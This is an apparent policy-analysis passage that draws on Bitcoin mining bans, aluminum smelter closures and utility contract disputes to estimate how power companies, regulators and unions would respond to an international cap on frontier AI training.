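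Electricity prices and consumption affect each other, so the effect of mining is hard to isolate. Benetton and colleagues therefore used the price of Bitcoin. A higher Bitcoin price gives miners a reason to use more electricity, but generally not a household or a bakery. They combined monthly electricity use in each town with local wholesale prices and controlled for temperature. A 10% rise in the price of Bitcoin was associated with a rise of about 1.4% in the wholesale price of electricity. They then compared the electricity prices their model predicted at Bitcoin's average price in 2016, before the mining boom, with those it predicted at the average price in 2018.

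| Group | Estimated yearly effect of mining |
|---|---|
| Households | $204 million in extra costs, or $88 each |
| Small businesses | $92 million in extra costs, or $168 each |
| Local governments | Almost $40 million in extra tax revenue |
| Electricity providers | Up to $415 million in extra revenue, and at least $62 million in extra profit |

The tax revenue offset about 14% of the cost to households and small businesses. At different points, the paper gives the remaining loss as $257 million, $250 million and $241 million.

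These estimates are probably too high. Bitcoin's average price rose from about $600 in 2016 to $7,500 in 2018, so the model implies that mining raised wholesale electricity prices by 44%:

(7,500 ÷ 600)^0.145 = 1.44

That is a very large effect for mines in 15 communities. The winter in which Bitcoin peaked was also unusually cold, and cold weather can raise the price of the gas that power plants burn. Controlling for temperature may not remove all of the cold's effect.

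The findings on who gained and who lost are more convincing than the totals. Towns in counties with mines collected perhaps $70 more in tax per resident, while customers across upstate New York paid higher electricity prices. A town could therefore gain from mining even if the region lost. Similarly, Loudoun County collects property tax from data centers while customers across PJM pay higher capacity prices.

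Chinese cities had a different problem because provinces fixed electricity prices and sometimes had to ration supply. Benetton and colleagues found that after miners arrived in 52 inland cities, investment fell by about 19% and wages by 10% relative to other cities, but government revenue didn't fall. Effects that large are hard to believe, but the pattern could explain why local officials might welcome miners even when other businesses had reason to object.

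### Utilities that wanted fewer miners

Cheap hydropower attracted two cryptocurrency mining companies to Plattsburgh, a small city in northern New York, and in early 2018 they accounted for about 10% of local demand. During the cold winter the city had to buy extra power at higher prices, and mining added nearly $10 to households' bills that January. The city council unanimously banned new mining for 18 months, and businesses' electricity use soon returned to its normal pattern.

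NYMPA, an association of municipal utilities in the state, also complained in February 2018 that miners wanted very large amounts of power, created few jobs and might suddenly move away. State regulators approved separate rates for miners that July. AEP Ohio made similar complaints about data centers in 2024, when it applied for its tariff.

The biggest dispute was in British Columbia, where the province owns the main utility, BC Hydro. A BC Hydro report said that mining bans in China, Algeria and some US states had greatly increased miners' demand for power in the province, according to CJME. In December 2022 the provincial cabinet ordered regulators to relieve BC Hydro for 18 months of its duty to serve new mines. The province wanted to keep rates low and save the electricity for uses such as electric vehicles and heat pumps.

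Conifex, a forestry company that was also building a business hosting mining machines, had two planned sites among the projects on hold, and it sued. It wanted about 2.5 million MWh a year, nearly half the output of the province's new Site C dam (TheEnergyMag's *British Columbia Court Upholds Bitcoin Mining Power Limits* (2025)). That averages 285 MW, more than Yunnan's 246 hydropower stations had been supplying to miners.

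Conifex lost in the province's Supreme Court in 2024 and again in the Court of Appeal in 2025. By then the province had passed a law that explicitly let the cabinet regulate electricity service to miners. The cabinet extended the first pause by 18 months on the day it ended, the Prince George Citizen reported. A temporary limit on computing can therefore last much longer than the original order, especially when the utility wants it extended.

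BC Hydro and Plattsburgh had a limited supply of cheap hydropower, so a large new customer threatened to raise everyone else's bills. Sichuan's small producers had surplus power and wanted to keep miners as customers. Utilities face a similar choice with AI data centers, but an investor-owned utility such as Entergy profits from building new plants, so it may welcome a large customer even when power is short.

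### How well the comparison fits AI

China's mining ban may have removed about as much load as a cap on frontier training would. Cambridge estimates that Bitcoin mining used 89 TWh worldwide in 2021, or about 10 GW on average. China's 46% share before the ban would be 4.7 GW. In the middle case, a training cap at the end of 2026 would remove 6 GW worldwide.

But mining was spread among many small suppliers. The Yunnan stations sold miners an average of less than 1 MW each, while a single AI campus can need 2 GW or more. Losing a miner could hurt the owner of one small dam, but losing Hyperion could leave Entergy's customers paying for several large power plants. Utilities could also lose much more future growth under a cap than the 6 GW suggests.

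AI companies have also signed much longer contracts than miners did and have more money to honor them. NYMPA feared that miners would leave without warning, whereas Amazon has committed to buying power from Talen until 2042. These contracts would protect power companies after a training cap only if they remained enforceable. A treaty or law that voided them, as Chinese courts voided mining contracts, would remove the minimum charges that utilities and their customers rely on.

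Bitcoin machines can do little except mine, so China's ban left their owners to move, hide or sell them. AI chips can switch from training to inference in the same data center, so a training cap that allowed inference would be easier on existing hosts than China's ban was.

China's experience is a poor guide to the politics of a cap in the United States. Beijing could overrule Sichuan in about two weeks and punish officials who resisted, while an American president would have to deal with Congress, the courts and governors. British Columbia shows that courts in a democracy may accept limits on electricity for computing, but those limits applied to new connections. Closing a data center that already had customers and a power contract would probably meet much more resistance.

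The biggest difference between these bans and an international cap is that miners could relocate. China's ban benefited some hosts by sending business to Kazakhstan and Texas, and Benetton and colleagues warn that a local ban mostly moves mining to another community. If all the major countries enforced a cap, Texas couldn't gain training campuses that China had lost. Host regions would not have to worry about losing business to a neighbor, but power companies around the world would have the same reason to oppose the agreement.

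Covert computing would still be possible on a small scale. One of the stations for sale in 2021 had a capacity of 200 kW, enough for about 117 H100 chips at 1.7 kW each. Those chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run in just over three months, but would need more than a century to match the run that produced Grok 3. Inspectors would have to worry about small hidden sites, but these wouldn't replace the electricity sales a utility lost when a developer canceled a large campus.

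Miners have since joined the AI industry. Bitcoin mining became less profitable in 2026, and companies including Hut 8, Core Scientific and TeraWulf signed multibillion-dollar deals to use their sites and power for AI. Hut 8's contracts total $26.6 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026). A site with a large grid connection can therefore remain valuable after its first use declines, if another industry wants the power. These companies could try to return to mining after a training cap, but they would need new machines, and they left mining because AI paid better.

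## What happened to utilities that lost aluminum smelters

An aluminum smelter is a closer match for a large AI campus than most Bitcoin mines, which were small customers, because it can draw 400 to 500 MW around the clock for decades. Smelters use electric current to separate the metal from dissolved ore, so cheap power can decide whether they survive. Since 2013, utilities in Kentucky, Ohio and Missouri have lost smelters, while power companies in New Zealand have kept theirs by repeatedly agreeing to new terms. Politicians and regulators usually asked other customers or taxpayers to help keep a smelter before it left, and regulators then had to divide the loss among the people who remained.

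### How Big Rivers came to depend on two smelters

Big Rivers Electric is a nonprofit cooperative that generates power for its owners, three local cooperatives in western Kentucky that had about 112,000 customers in 2013. It also supplied two smelters. Hawesville needed 482 MW and Sebree needed 385 MW, according to Concentric Energy Advisors' *Focused Management Audit of Big Rivers Electric Corporation* (2015), which state regulators commissioned. Everyone else on the system needed about 650 MW.

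Big Rivers opened the Wilson coal plant in the early 1980s without enough demand for the power, and regulators repeatedly refused to let it charge customers for the plant. It then defaulted on its debt, as KIUC (2013), a group of large industrial customers, recalled in a legal brief. Regulators later tied the smelters' electricity price to the world price of aluminum, while other customers paid fixed rates. Big Rivers still went bankrupt, and in 1998 it leased its plants to another company for 25 years.

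By 2007 the smelters were buying part of their power on the market for $50 to $60 per megawatt-hour, about twice what they paid under their other contracts. They said they couldn't survive if they had to buy all their power at market prices. Big Rivers ended the lease in 2009 and took back its plants to supply the smelters at cost. Regulators approved the deal to protect the regional economy. The deal's main weakness was a clause that let either smelter leave on one year's notice if it was going to close.

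### Two closure notices, but no closures

Shale gas then made market power cheaper than Big Rivers' coal power, and aluminum prices stayed low. Century Aluminum gave notice for Hawesville in August 2012, and Rio Tinto Alcan did the same for Sebree in January 2013. A spokesman for Rio Tinto Alcan complained that Big Rivers wanted to raise the price from $50 to $60, according to WKYU's *Second Western Kentucky Smelter Says It's Shutting Down Over Electric Costs*.

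The contracts required each company to certify that it had decided in good faith to stop smelting. Neither smelter closed, because Century, which bought Sebree in June 2013, negotiated deals to run both plants on power from the wholesale market. To help, a group of state legislators known as the "smelter legislative caucus" met repeatedly with Century, and members filed bills in both chambers that would have let Hawesville buy directly from the market.

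Regulators approved the new arrangements in August 2013 and January 2014. *Brief of Kentucky Industrial Utility Customers, Inc* (2014) described the Sebree deal as a rate cut of about $72 million. Big Rivers still earned fees for carrying power to the smelters, but it no longer sold them electricity from its own plants.

### Who paid for the surplus plants

Big Rivers asked for two rate increases within six months. The figures below come mainly from the Kentucky Public Service Commission's orders on those requests, *Application of Big Rivers Electric Corporation for an Adjustment of Rates* and *Application of Big Rivers Electric Corporation for a General Adjustment in Rates* (2014).

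| | Loss of Hawesville | Loss of Sebree |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Big Rivers' own load | About 40% | About 35% |
| Share of revenue | About 35% | About 30% |
| Yearly increase requested | $74.5 million | $70.4 million |
| Yearly increase granted | $54.2 million | $36.2 million |
| Surplus plant | Coleman, 443 MW | Wilson, 417 MW |
| Yearly depreciation left out of rates | $6.2 million | $20.2 million |

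The commission granted 62% of the money Big Rivers requested. About $18.3 million of the first increase fell on the Sebree smelter, which left three months later. The remaining customers' share of both increases was:

$30.5 million (homes and small businesses) + $5.5 million (large industry) + $36.2 million (second increase) = $72.2 million a year

That works out to about $640 per customer, although factories paid much more than households. Reserve funds from the 2009 deal delayed the effect. The Associated Press (2014) reported that once those funds ran out, the second increase would add about $15 a month to the average residential bill.

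Other parties disagreed about who should pay for Big Rivers' surplus plants, though nobody accused it of building too much for the smelters. Kentucky's attorney general argued that the remaining customers owed nothing for plants they didn't need. KIUC wanted those customers to pay 31.3% of the plants' cost, which was their share of sales before the smelters left. It said the lenders should absorb the other 68.7% because they had known the smelters might leave. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted Big Rivers to consider bankruptcy.

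The commission rejected all these proposals. It found that the surplus came from an attempt to save the smelters, which the smelters themselves had supported, not from bad planning. Big Rivers also had no shareholders who could take a loss. It had financed its plants mostly with debt, so the commission feared that a large disallowance would lead to default.

The commission said it would be unfair to charge customers the full cost, and it left the two plants' depreciation out of rates. But it told Big Rivers to record that depreciation as a regulatory asset, an amount a utility may ask to collect later. Big Rivers began charging these costs against its income in 2021. The lenders took no loss, and the commission's decision mostly delayed customers' payments.

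When a large customer leaves, a cooperative's other customers have more to lose than those of a utility whose shareholders can absorb part of the cost.

### A recovery that is still unfinished

Big Rivers had prepared for the smelters to leave. It had built a power line to export surplus electricity and finished a detailed plan three months before Century gave notice. But the low market prices that drew the smelters away also reduced what Big Rivers could get for its surplus. In the year to September 2013, it earned a margin of only $9.6 million on outside sales. Entergy could have the same trouble selling surplus power after a training cap.

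In January 2014 Big Rivers planned to idle both Coleman and Wilson and cut about 188 jobs, according to the Associated Press (2014). It shut down Coleman that May but found enough outside buyers to keep Wilson running, as Coal Age's *Kentucky's Wilson Plant Will Continue to Run* reported. Contractors finished demolishing Coleman in December 2025.

Moody's *Big Rivers Electric Corporation* (2017) still rated the cooperative below investment grade and named its surplus capacity as a main constraint. All three major rating agencies restored it to investment grade in 2022, more than eight years after the Sebree smelter left. A Nucor steel mill, a large new customer, began operating in 2023.

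At the end of 2025, Big Rivers still had $181.4 million on its books under the heading of smelter losses, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Electronic Application of Big Rivers Electric Corporation for Annual Review* (2026). That is about $1,500 for each of the 121,000 customers its member cooperatives now serve. The total includes the cost of closing another old plant, so it overstates the losses caused by the smelters' departure, but most of it relates to Coleman, judging by the breakdown that Big Rivers (2025) gave a year earlier. Big Rivers expects to pay it off in about ten more years, so customers could still be paying in 2036, more than two decades after the smelters left.

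### Discounts that didn't save Ormet or Noranda

Regulators in Ohio and Missouri tried to keep smelters by lowering their electricity prices, and failed.

Ormet employed about 1,000 people at a smelter in Hannibal, Ohio, and bought its power from AEP Ohio. In 2009 Ohio's utilities commission approved a ten-year arrangement that linked Ormet's power price to the price of aluminum. AEP Ohio's other customers covered most of the discount, up to about $54 million a year, or $54,000 per job. The commission also tied the discount to the number of people Ormet employed.

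Ormet filed for bankruptcy in February 2013 and asked for more help. The commission granted part of the request that October, but Ormet said it wasn't enough and stopped production within days. The other customers couldn't get back what they had already paid. The discount probably gave the town a few more years of work, which may have helped during a recession, but it didn't make the business profitable when aluminum prices were low.

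Noranda's smelter in New Madrid, Missouri, was the largest customer of the utility Ameren Missouri. State regulators refused Noranda a special rate in 2014, then approved one in April 2015 and raised other customers' rates to pay for it. They required Noranda to keep a minimum workforce and invest in the smelter. Noranda filed for bankruptcy in February 2016 and closed the smelter in March. Ameren's shareholders absorbed some of the lost revenue until 2017, when regulators set new rates based on sales without Noranda.

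A new owner, Magnitude 7 Metals, later reopened part of the New Madrid smelter but shut it down again in January 2024. That left four working primary smelters in the United States, according to Fastmarkets' *Century Aluminum to build green aluminium smelter in the US*.

In both states, electricity was only one of the smelter's problems. A power discount can keep a customer that has a slightly cheaper option elsewhere, but it is much less likely to save one whose product has stopped making money. Cheaper power would likewise do little for a data center developer if the main use of its campus became illegal, especially since electricity is a much smaller share of the cost of AI computing than of aluminum.

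### Why Tiwai Point kept winning new contracts

The Tiwai Point smelter in southern New Zealand uses about an eighth of the country's electricity. Its majority owner, the mining company Rio Tinto, has threatened to close it several times. In 2013 the power company Meridian agreed to a lower electricity price, and the government paid the smelter NZ$30 million. The government owned Meridian and was about to sell almost half of it to investors, who would have paid less for a company that had just lost its biggest customer.

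In July 2020 Rio Tinto announced that it would close the smelter the following year. Six months later it accepted another price cut and agreed to stay until the end of 2024. In May 2024 it signed 20-year contracts with Meridian and two other producers. The contracts let the producers pay the smelter to use less power when low rainfall reduces hydropower output.

Rio Tinto's threats worked because the smelter was so large that closing it would have lowered electricity prices for everyone. Suppose a producer has 1,500 MW of hydropower and sells 500 MW of it to a smelter. It can sell the other 1,000 MW for $60 per megawatt-hour while the smelter is open, but for only $45 if the smelter closes and its 500 MW goes back on the market.

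hourly revenue without the smelter = 1,500 × $45 = $67,500

hourly revenue from other customers with the smelter = 1,000 × $60 = $60,000

lowest price worth accepting from the smelter = ($67,500 − $60,000) ÷ 500 = $15

The producer would be better off selling to the smelter at $20 than losing it, even though other buyers would pay $45. New Zealand's electricity regulator raised this concern after the 2021 deal, finding that the smelter's low price was probably keeping prices higher for everyone else.

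A large power producer in PJM could have a similar reason to offer data centers a discount if demand started to fall, although its other customers would prefer the lower prices that weaker demand would bring.

### Washington State's unfinished nuclear plants

Utilities can also build for demand that never arrives. In the 1970s the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities, began building five nuclear reactors. The region's utilities expected electricity use to keep growing quickly, partly because it had done so for decades. But growth slowed, and the reactors' estimated total cost rose from about $4 billion to about $24 billion. The group finished only one.

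The Washington Public Power Supply System canceled reactors 4 and 5 in January 1982. Eighty-eight utilities had signed contracts to pay for them even if they never produced any power, but in June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that Washington's public utilities had lacked the legal authority to sign them. Without those payments, the group defaulted that summer on $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest municipal default in US history at the time. Investors recovered about $750 million through lawsuits, a third of what they had lent, before legal fees.

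Reactors 1 and 3 also remained unfinished, but the investors who bought their bonds lost nothing. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells hydropower across the Northwest, had backed the bonds, so its customers repaid them through their electricity rates over the following decades.

The same organization had relied on the same kind of forecasts for all of these reactors, but investors lost money on one pair and electricity customers paid for the other because the contracts were different. AEP Ohio's minimum charges and Meta's contracts in Louisiana are safer in one way than the Washington contracts, because state regulators have approved such terms. But the 1983 ruling shows that a court can decide that a promise to pay "no matter what" was never valid.

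### Jobs per megawatt

Politicians had more jobs to defend at a smelter than they would at a data center of the same size. The Associated Press (2014) reported about 700 jobs at the Hawesville smelter and 500 at the Sebree smelter.

| Site | Permanent jobs | Power | Jobs per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawesville smelter, 2014 | About 700 | 482 MW | 1.5 |
| Sebree smelter, 2014 | About 500 | 385 MW | 1.3 |
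| Data center under construction at Hawesville | About 95, plus the tenant's staff | 482 MW | At least 0.2 |
| Meta's Hyperion campus, as promised | 1,000 | 5,000 MW | 0.2 |

The tenant at Hawesville would need about 600 employees of its own there to match the smelter's workforce. That seems unlikely, because few people work at most data centers.

Kentucky is a fairly clear case of politicians putting jobs ahead of a utility. The legislators who supported Century wanted to let the Hawesville smelter stop buying Big Rivers' power, which would keep its workers employed but leave the utility with a surplus plant. If KIUC's $72 million was a yearly figure, the Sebree deal was worth about $144,000 per job a year. But KIUC had reason to choose an unflattering number, since its members would be paying for Big Rivers' surplus.

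The utilities commission was more concerned about Big Rivers. It approved the smelters' departure, but then raised other customers' rates because it didn't want to "undermine Big Rivers' financial integrity". In New Zealand the government had reasons to protect both the power companies, most of which it owned, and the smelter, which was a major employer in a remote region. The employment conditions in Ohio and Missouri suggest that regulators there were mainly paying for jobs.

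A data center owner asking for similar help could offer only about a seventh as many jobs per megawatt, but more tax revenue. The developer of the Hawesville data center expects to generate more than $22 million in local taxes in its first full year, or about $2,400 for each of Hancock County's roughly 9,000 residents. That revenue would matter a great deal to the county and its schools, but a lower tax payment is harder to rally the public against than 700 layoffs.

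### A data center on the Hawesville site

Buying power at market prices kept the Hawesville smelter open for another nine years but exposed it to rising prices. Century shut it down in the summer of 2022 after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices. The smelter's power cost had more than tripled from its historical average, according to Fastmarkets' *Century's Hawesville smelter to close as energy soars, Aluminium prices slump*.

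The site's grid connection proved more valuable than the smelter. Century Aluminum's *Hawesville to be redeveloped into high tech campus* (2026) announced the site's sale to TeraWulf, one of the Bitcoin miners that have moved into AI, with Century keeping a minority stake. In July Anthropic agreed to lease the planned data center for 20 years. Alcoa has also been trying to sell ten former smelter sites in the United States and in April was close to selling one in upstate New York to a Bitcoin mining company, according to Bloomberg's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026).

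Big Rivers has negotiated very different terms this time. Its *Justified DataPower LLC/TeraWulf Inc. Retail Electric Service Agreement* (2026) describes a 15-year contract that requires TeraWulf to pay for 482 MW for at least the first six years. Big Rivers will buy the electricity on the regional market and pass on the full cost, so it doesn't have to build a plant or reserve an existing one. State regulators were still reviewing the contract in August.

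The data center would also help Big Rivers pay off the costs left by the smelters' departure. TeraWulf expects to pay Big Rivers more than $15 million a year on top of the cost of power, and more than $10 million for transmission, according to its *Energy Plan Submitted to the Kentucky Energy and Environment Cabinet*. Big Rivers has to use 60% of its surplus income above a set level to pay down the smelter costs. If all $25 million counted as surplus, $15 million a year would go toward those costs. Big Rivers reduced the balance by about $14.1 million in 2025, before adding new demolition costs. At the combined rate, it could clear the remaining $181.4 million in a little over six years instead of ten.

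The contract protects Big Rivers better against falling demand than against a bankruptcy. TeraWulf has to post collateral worth two of its highest monthly bills and cover the yearly cost of reserving capacity, which is far less than six years of minimum payments. If TeraWulf failed and nobody took over the site, Big Rivers could lose about $25 million a year in income, though it wouldn't have another idle power plant to pay for.

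## How each group would be likely to respond to a cap on frontier training

A utility's response to a training cap depends partly on how its contracts deal with government action. Minimum charges protect the utility when a large customer decides to use less power, but they may not when a government orders the customer to stop.

### Whether a treaty would excuse a data center from paying

Many contracts have a force majeure clause, which suspends a party's duties when something outside its control prevents it from carrying them out. The clause in TeraWulf's contract for the Hawesville site covers "restraints of the government" and a failure to get supplies or permits because of future laws, which could include a treaty's rules on AI chips. But it suspends only duties "other than payment obligations", according to the version that Big Rivers filed with regulators. TeraWulf would still owe for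 482 MW in the first six years, even if a cap closed the campus.

A halt to construction could prevent the contract's minimum payments from starting. The 15-year term begins only when TeraWulf reports that the campus is complete or its peak demand passes 50 MW. If neither happens within three years of the contract taking effect, any party may cancel it, probably before the payments have begun.

TeraWulf could also stop paying. Big Rivers could then end the contract and sue, but the contract limits damages to direct losses and excludes lost profits. TeraWulf's lawyers might argue that fees for future years are lost profits.

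Pennsylvania's utility commission adopted a model tariff that, like AEP Ohio's, holds customers to minimum charges if they choose to reduce or end service, according to K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff for Large Load Customers* (2026). Developers there could also argue that reducing or ending service to obey a law isn't a choice. A Maryland bill that died in committee in 2025 would have avoided this problem. It required minimum charges whenever a data center's service shrank or ended, with no mention of choice, according to the summary in the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026).

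Regulators could also change the terms after a cap. AEP Ohio's tariff book lets the state commission cancel or modify any rate or rule, so data center owners could ask for relief while households' advocates asked the commission to keep the terms unchanged. An owner can also transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another customer, but AEP Ohio requires the new customer to be on the data center tariff too, so a steel mill wouldn't qualify. Few data centers would want the capacity if a cap had hit the whole industry.

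Power purchase agreements commonly treat government orders as force majeure but bar buyers from invoking the clause just because they can't use or resell the power at a profit. The exit terms that Microsoft, Google and Amazon agreed to are not public. If those terms follow this pattern, a cap on training runs probably wouldn't excuse the companies from paying, because they could still legally buy the electricity and use it for inference.

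American courts have been reluctant to release a customer from a contract when a new rule has damaged the customer's business but not destroyed it. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), California's supreme court held a car dealer to its lease after wartime rules restricted sales of new cars, partly because the building still had other uses.

A data center usually depends on several contracts. *AI Data Center Force Majeure Litigation*, a client briefing from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, discusses whether relief under one extends to the others. If Anthropic's lease at Hawesville let it stop paying rent after a cap while TeraWulf still owed Big Rivers the minimum charge, TeraWulf could go bankrupt, and Big Rivers might then recover little more than the collateral behind that charge.

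Minimum charges would probably survive a ceiling on training runs, because data centers could stay open. Their survival would be much less certain if a ban closed sites. Congress could settle the question in the law implementing a treaty, by keeping the charges in force or canceling them. Utilities would have good reason to lobby over that decision even if they accepted the cap.

### What unions and power companies have supported so far

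The positions described here concern data center construction and grid connections, not AI training, so applying them to a training cap is an inference. Unions have come closest to taking a position on AI development itself, because the sponsors of the federal moratorium bill present it partly as a way to slow AI down (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

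Unions disagree about that bill. In May 2026 the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban on data center construction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). National Nurses United has endorsed the bill and objects to hospitals using AI to replace nurses' judgment. The president of the flight attendants' union wants a slowdown, but her union hasn't formally endorsed the bill. The American Federation of Teachers doesn't support a moratorium. In June their federation, the AFL-CIO, adopted a resolution that both sides could accept, in which it demanded union labor on data centers and asked technology companies to pay their share of energy and water costs.

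Companies were spending about $50 billion a year on data center construction in April, or 2.3% of all US construction spending. Construction unions might tolerate a training cap that did not affect this work. However, North America's Building Trades Unions has partnerships with OpenAI and Microsoft, and its chief of staff told Bloomberg Law that engaging with communities is part of what it offers companies. AI developers could ask it for the same help in opposing a training cap.

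Power companies faced a real limit on their growth in Texas on August 3, 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators and ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, to audit all data centers seeking a connection before approving any more. Customers had requested 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Walton's *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (2026) reported that BloombergNEF thought the order put a fifth of planned US data center capacity at risk of delay.

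According to New Project Media's *Texas data center pause garners industry support, but brings out behind-the-meter bulls*, several companies that might have been expected to object supported the Texas governor's data center pause, including the utility Oncor, its parent Sempra, Constellation and Vistra. A Constellation executive called the pause "a temporary measure that is manageable". Vistra's James Burke expected it to last a couple of months and said he would like to see the queues "culled". He predicted that only 12 to 15 GW of data center load would be installed by 2030, about 3% of what data centers had requested.

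Their support put little of their business at risk. Oncor had requests for 298 GW, but only 44 GW had qualified for the first round of ERCOT's new review, and Oncor's $47.5 billion investment plan included no spending for that load, according to Utility Dive's *Oncor weighs impact of Texas data center freeze* (2026). An audit that removed speculative projects would also help the serious ones these companies hoped to supply. They could respond very differently to a permanent cap.

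Oncor was also conciliatory when it had more at stake. In July the lieutenant governor and several state senators asked regulators to reject high-voltage lines in West Texas that landowners opposed. The lines account for about $5 billion of Oncor's plan, yet its executives said they understood the lawmakers' position. A utility needs state officials' goodwill for many other decisions, so it may be cautious about a public fight over data centers.

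Public opinion gave both Abbott and the companies reason to be careful. In a University of Texas poll, 56% of respondents opposed data centers in their communities and 29% supported them. *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold* (Webb, 2026) described the order as a striking reversal by a governor seeking reelection. Abbott lost in November, but the utility commission has indicated it will ask the legislature that meets in January 2027 for more authority over data centers, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

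Companies that supply gas power directly to data centers expected to gain from the Texas pause. The chief executive of Kodiak Gas Services said it "does nothing but benefit" businesses like his. An executive at Atlas Energy Solutions said customers who once discussed contracts of five to seven years now want 15 to 20, because they have given up on the grid. A training cap would be worse for these suppliers than the pause, since it would reduce demand for power from any source.

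### Likely responses to three kinds of cap

The table applies if inference stays legal and owners can still replace old servers during a construction halt. The responses are inferred from what each group would lose and how it has behaved in milder disputes.

| Group | What it would lose, and when | Who else could pay | Ceiling on training runs | Limit on total computing | Halt to construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
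| Entergy Louisiana | Profits on planned plants, at once; unpaid plant costs, if Meta's payments stop | Meta, then other customers | Seek payment | Oppose | Oppose |
| AEP Ohio | Profits on planned lines, over several years | Data centers, then other grid users | Stay neutral | Oppose | Oppose |
| Producers with running plants | Market revenue, within months; capacity payments, after about two years | Technology companies with long contracts | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose |
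| Developers of new reactors | Orders for the 2030s, at once | Technology companies that prepaid; federal taxpayers | Seek payment | Oppose | Oppose |
| Virginia's government | Income from construction, within two years; electricity tax, if servers shut down | State taxpayers | Stay neutral | Stay neutral | Split |
| Loudoun County | Tax on new servers, from the next tax year | Homeowners | Stay neutral | Oppose | Stay neutral |
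| Construction unions | Work on new campuses, within two years | Federal taxpayers, through aid to workers | Stay neutral | Oppose | Oppose |
| Entergy's other customers | Meta's share of common costs, if it leaves | Meta or Entergy's shareholders | Support now, oppose later | Support now, oppose later | Support now, oppose later |
| Households in New Jersey | Nothing; bills could fall after about two years | No loss to cover | Support | Support | Support |

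Entergy's customers would go from supporting a cap to opposing it once the company has built its next seven gas plants. If the commission approves the plants on December 16, a treaty negotiated after 2030 would therefore face more opposition in Louisiana than one negotiated now.

AEP Ohio would probably tolerate a cap on training, because it chose to stop taking new data center requests in central Ohio for more than two years. A construction halt would be more serious because it would also block projects that developers have already signed contracts for.

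Virginia and Loudoun County could disagree about a limit on total computing, because a drop in server purchases would mainly hurt the county's budget.

Producers are the only group in the table likely to oppose all three designs. Even a ceiling on training runs would lower the demand forecasts that support capacity prices, and investors would probably react at once. Talen would be less worried than most because Amazon has committed to buying most of Susquehanna's output.

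### How hard they would fight

As in a rate case, companies would have much more reason than households to hire lobbyists. Entergy's shareholders could lose most of the $8 billion they expect to earn on the projects now before Louisiana's commission, while a household in New Jersey might save about $100 a year.

The US Senate also gives regional interests a lot of power. A formal treaty needs the support of two thirds of senators present, so 34 senators, the number from only 17 states, can block it. Utilities have approved or proposed tariffs for large loads in 36 states. A president could avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement and asking Congress for an ordinary law, but the next president might find that agreement easier to leave than a treaty.

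A utility campaigning against a cap would probably talk about jobs, electricity bills and China, since few voters care about its rate base. The jobs argument would work best if construction unions joined the campaign. The China argument is convincing against a moratorium that binds only the United States, but much less convincing against a treaty that China has signed. Opponents of such a treaty would have to argue that China would cheat, and could point to the Bitcoin mining that continued there after the 2021 ban.

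However, power companies may have other customers. Bank of America expected data center demand to outgrow utilities' planned capacity by more than 100 GW through 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans*). If a cap removed 35 GW of expected demand, half the AI growth projected to 2030, utilities would still be more than 65 GW short on that forecast. The bank expected on-site gas plants and batteries to help fill the gap, so suppliers of that equipment might lose business before utilities did.

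This reassurance is only as good as the forecast, and the requests in Texas and Ohio suggest that many forecasts are too high. It also matters who else is selling. AEP's subsidiaries in Indiana, West Virginia and Kentucky acquired 750 MW of generating capacity for data centers that never came, and they now want to sell it into PJM's market, according to EUCI, which trains utility staff. If all of it earned the auction price:

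July 2026 price: 750 MW × $325 × 365 days = $89 million a year

2024–25 price: 750 MW × $28.92 × 365 days = $8 million a year

A utility that loses one data center in a tight market can recover much of its money this way. After a cap, many utilities would try to sell at once, and the price could fall toward the lower figure.

Finding another industry for an abandoned campus would also be hard. Heatmap's *A Backup Plan for the AI Boom* suggests that governments buy the grid connections of failed data centers and attract manufacturers to the sites. But it says new users probably couldn't pay as much as technology companies, and that obvious candidates such as aluminum and low-carbon steel lack a viable domestic market. According to the article, producers in wholesale markets would probably fare worse in a slump than utilities with captive customers, which fits the producers' broader opposition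 in the table.

The groups would also disagree with each other. Entergy and its customers would each want the other to pay for an idle plant, and the lower capacity prices that hurt Vistra would help factories in PJM. Construction unions and utilities have more in common, but union members can take work on an inference site in another state, which doesn't help the utility that lost a training campus.

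These groups would probably be divided and fairly cautious in resisting a cap on training runs, and power producers would oppose it most consistently. A limit on total computing would be much harder to pass because it would unite utilities, power producers, construction unions and counties that tax servers against it. They would join AI developers, who have more money and a more direct reason to fight.

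### Paying utilities to accept a cap

Compensation could weaken the opposition further, as it did for several aluminum smelters whose owners threatened to close them. State regulators already have ways to repay a utility for a plant that loses its customer, and the New Mexico commission lists securitization among them. Under securitization, the utility recovers its money at once by selling bonds, which its customers repay through a charge on their bills. This costs customers less than keeping the plant in the rate base because bondholders accept a lower return than shareholders.

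Suppose a plant has $1 billion left to pay, and customers repay it over 20 years. With the returns and taxes assumed for the example plant in the first section, they would pay $140 million in the first year and about $1.94 billion in total. With bonds at 5% interest:

yearly payment = $1 billion × 0.05 ÷ (1 − 1.05⁻²⁰) = $80 million

That comes to $1.60 billion over 20 years, a saving of about $340 million. The utility recovers its investment but gives up the profit it would have earned, so it might still oppose a cap that also ended its growth.

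Customers could reasonably object to paying even $1.60 billion for a plant they don't need. The federal government could cover the cost instead. Reimbursing the full $16.1 billion price of Entergy's ten gas plants would cost less than 2% of the nearly $1 trillion that Epoch AI expects companies to spend on AI chips and data centers in 2026. The national cost would be much larger, but many plants would keep some customers and wouldn't need full reimbursement.

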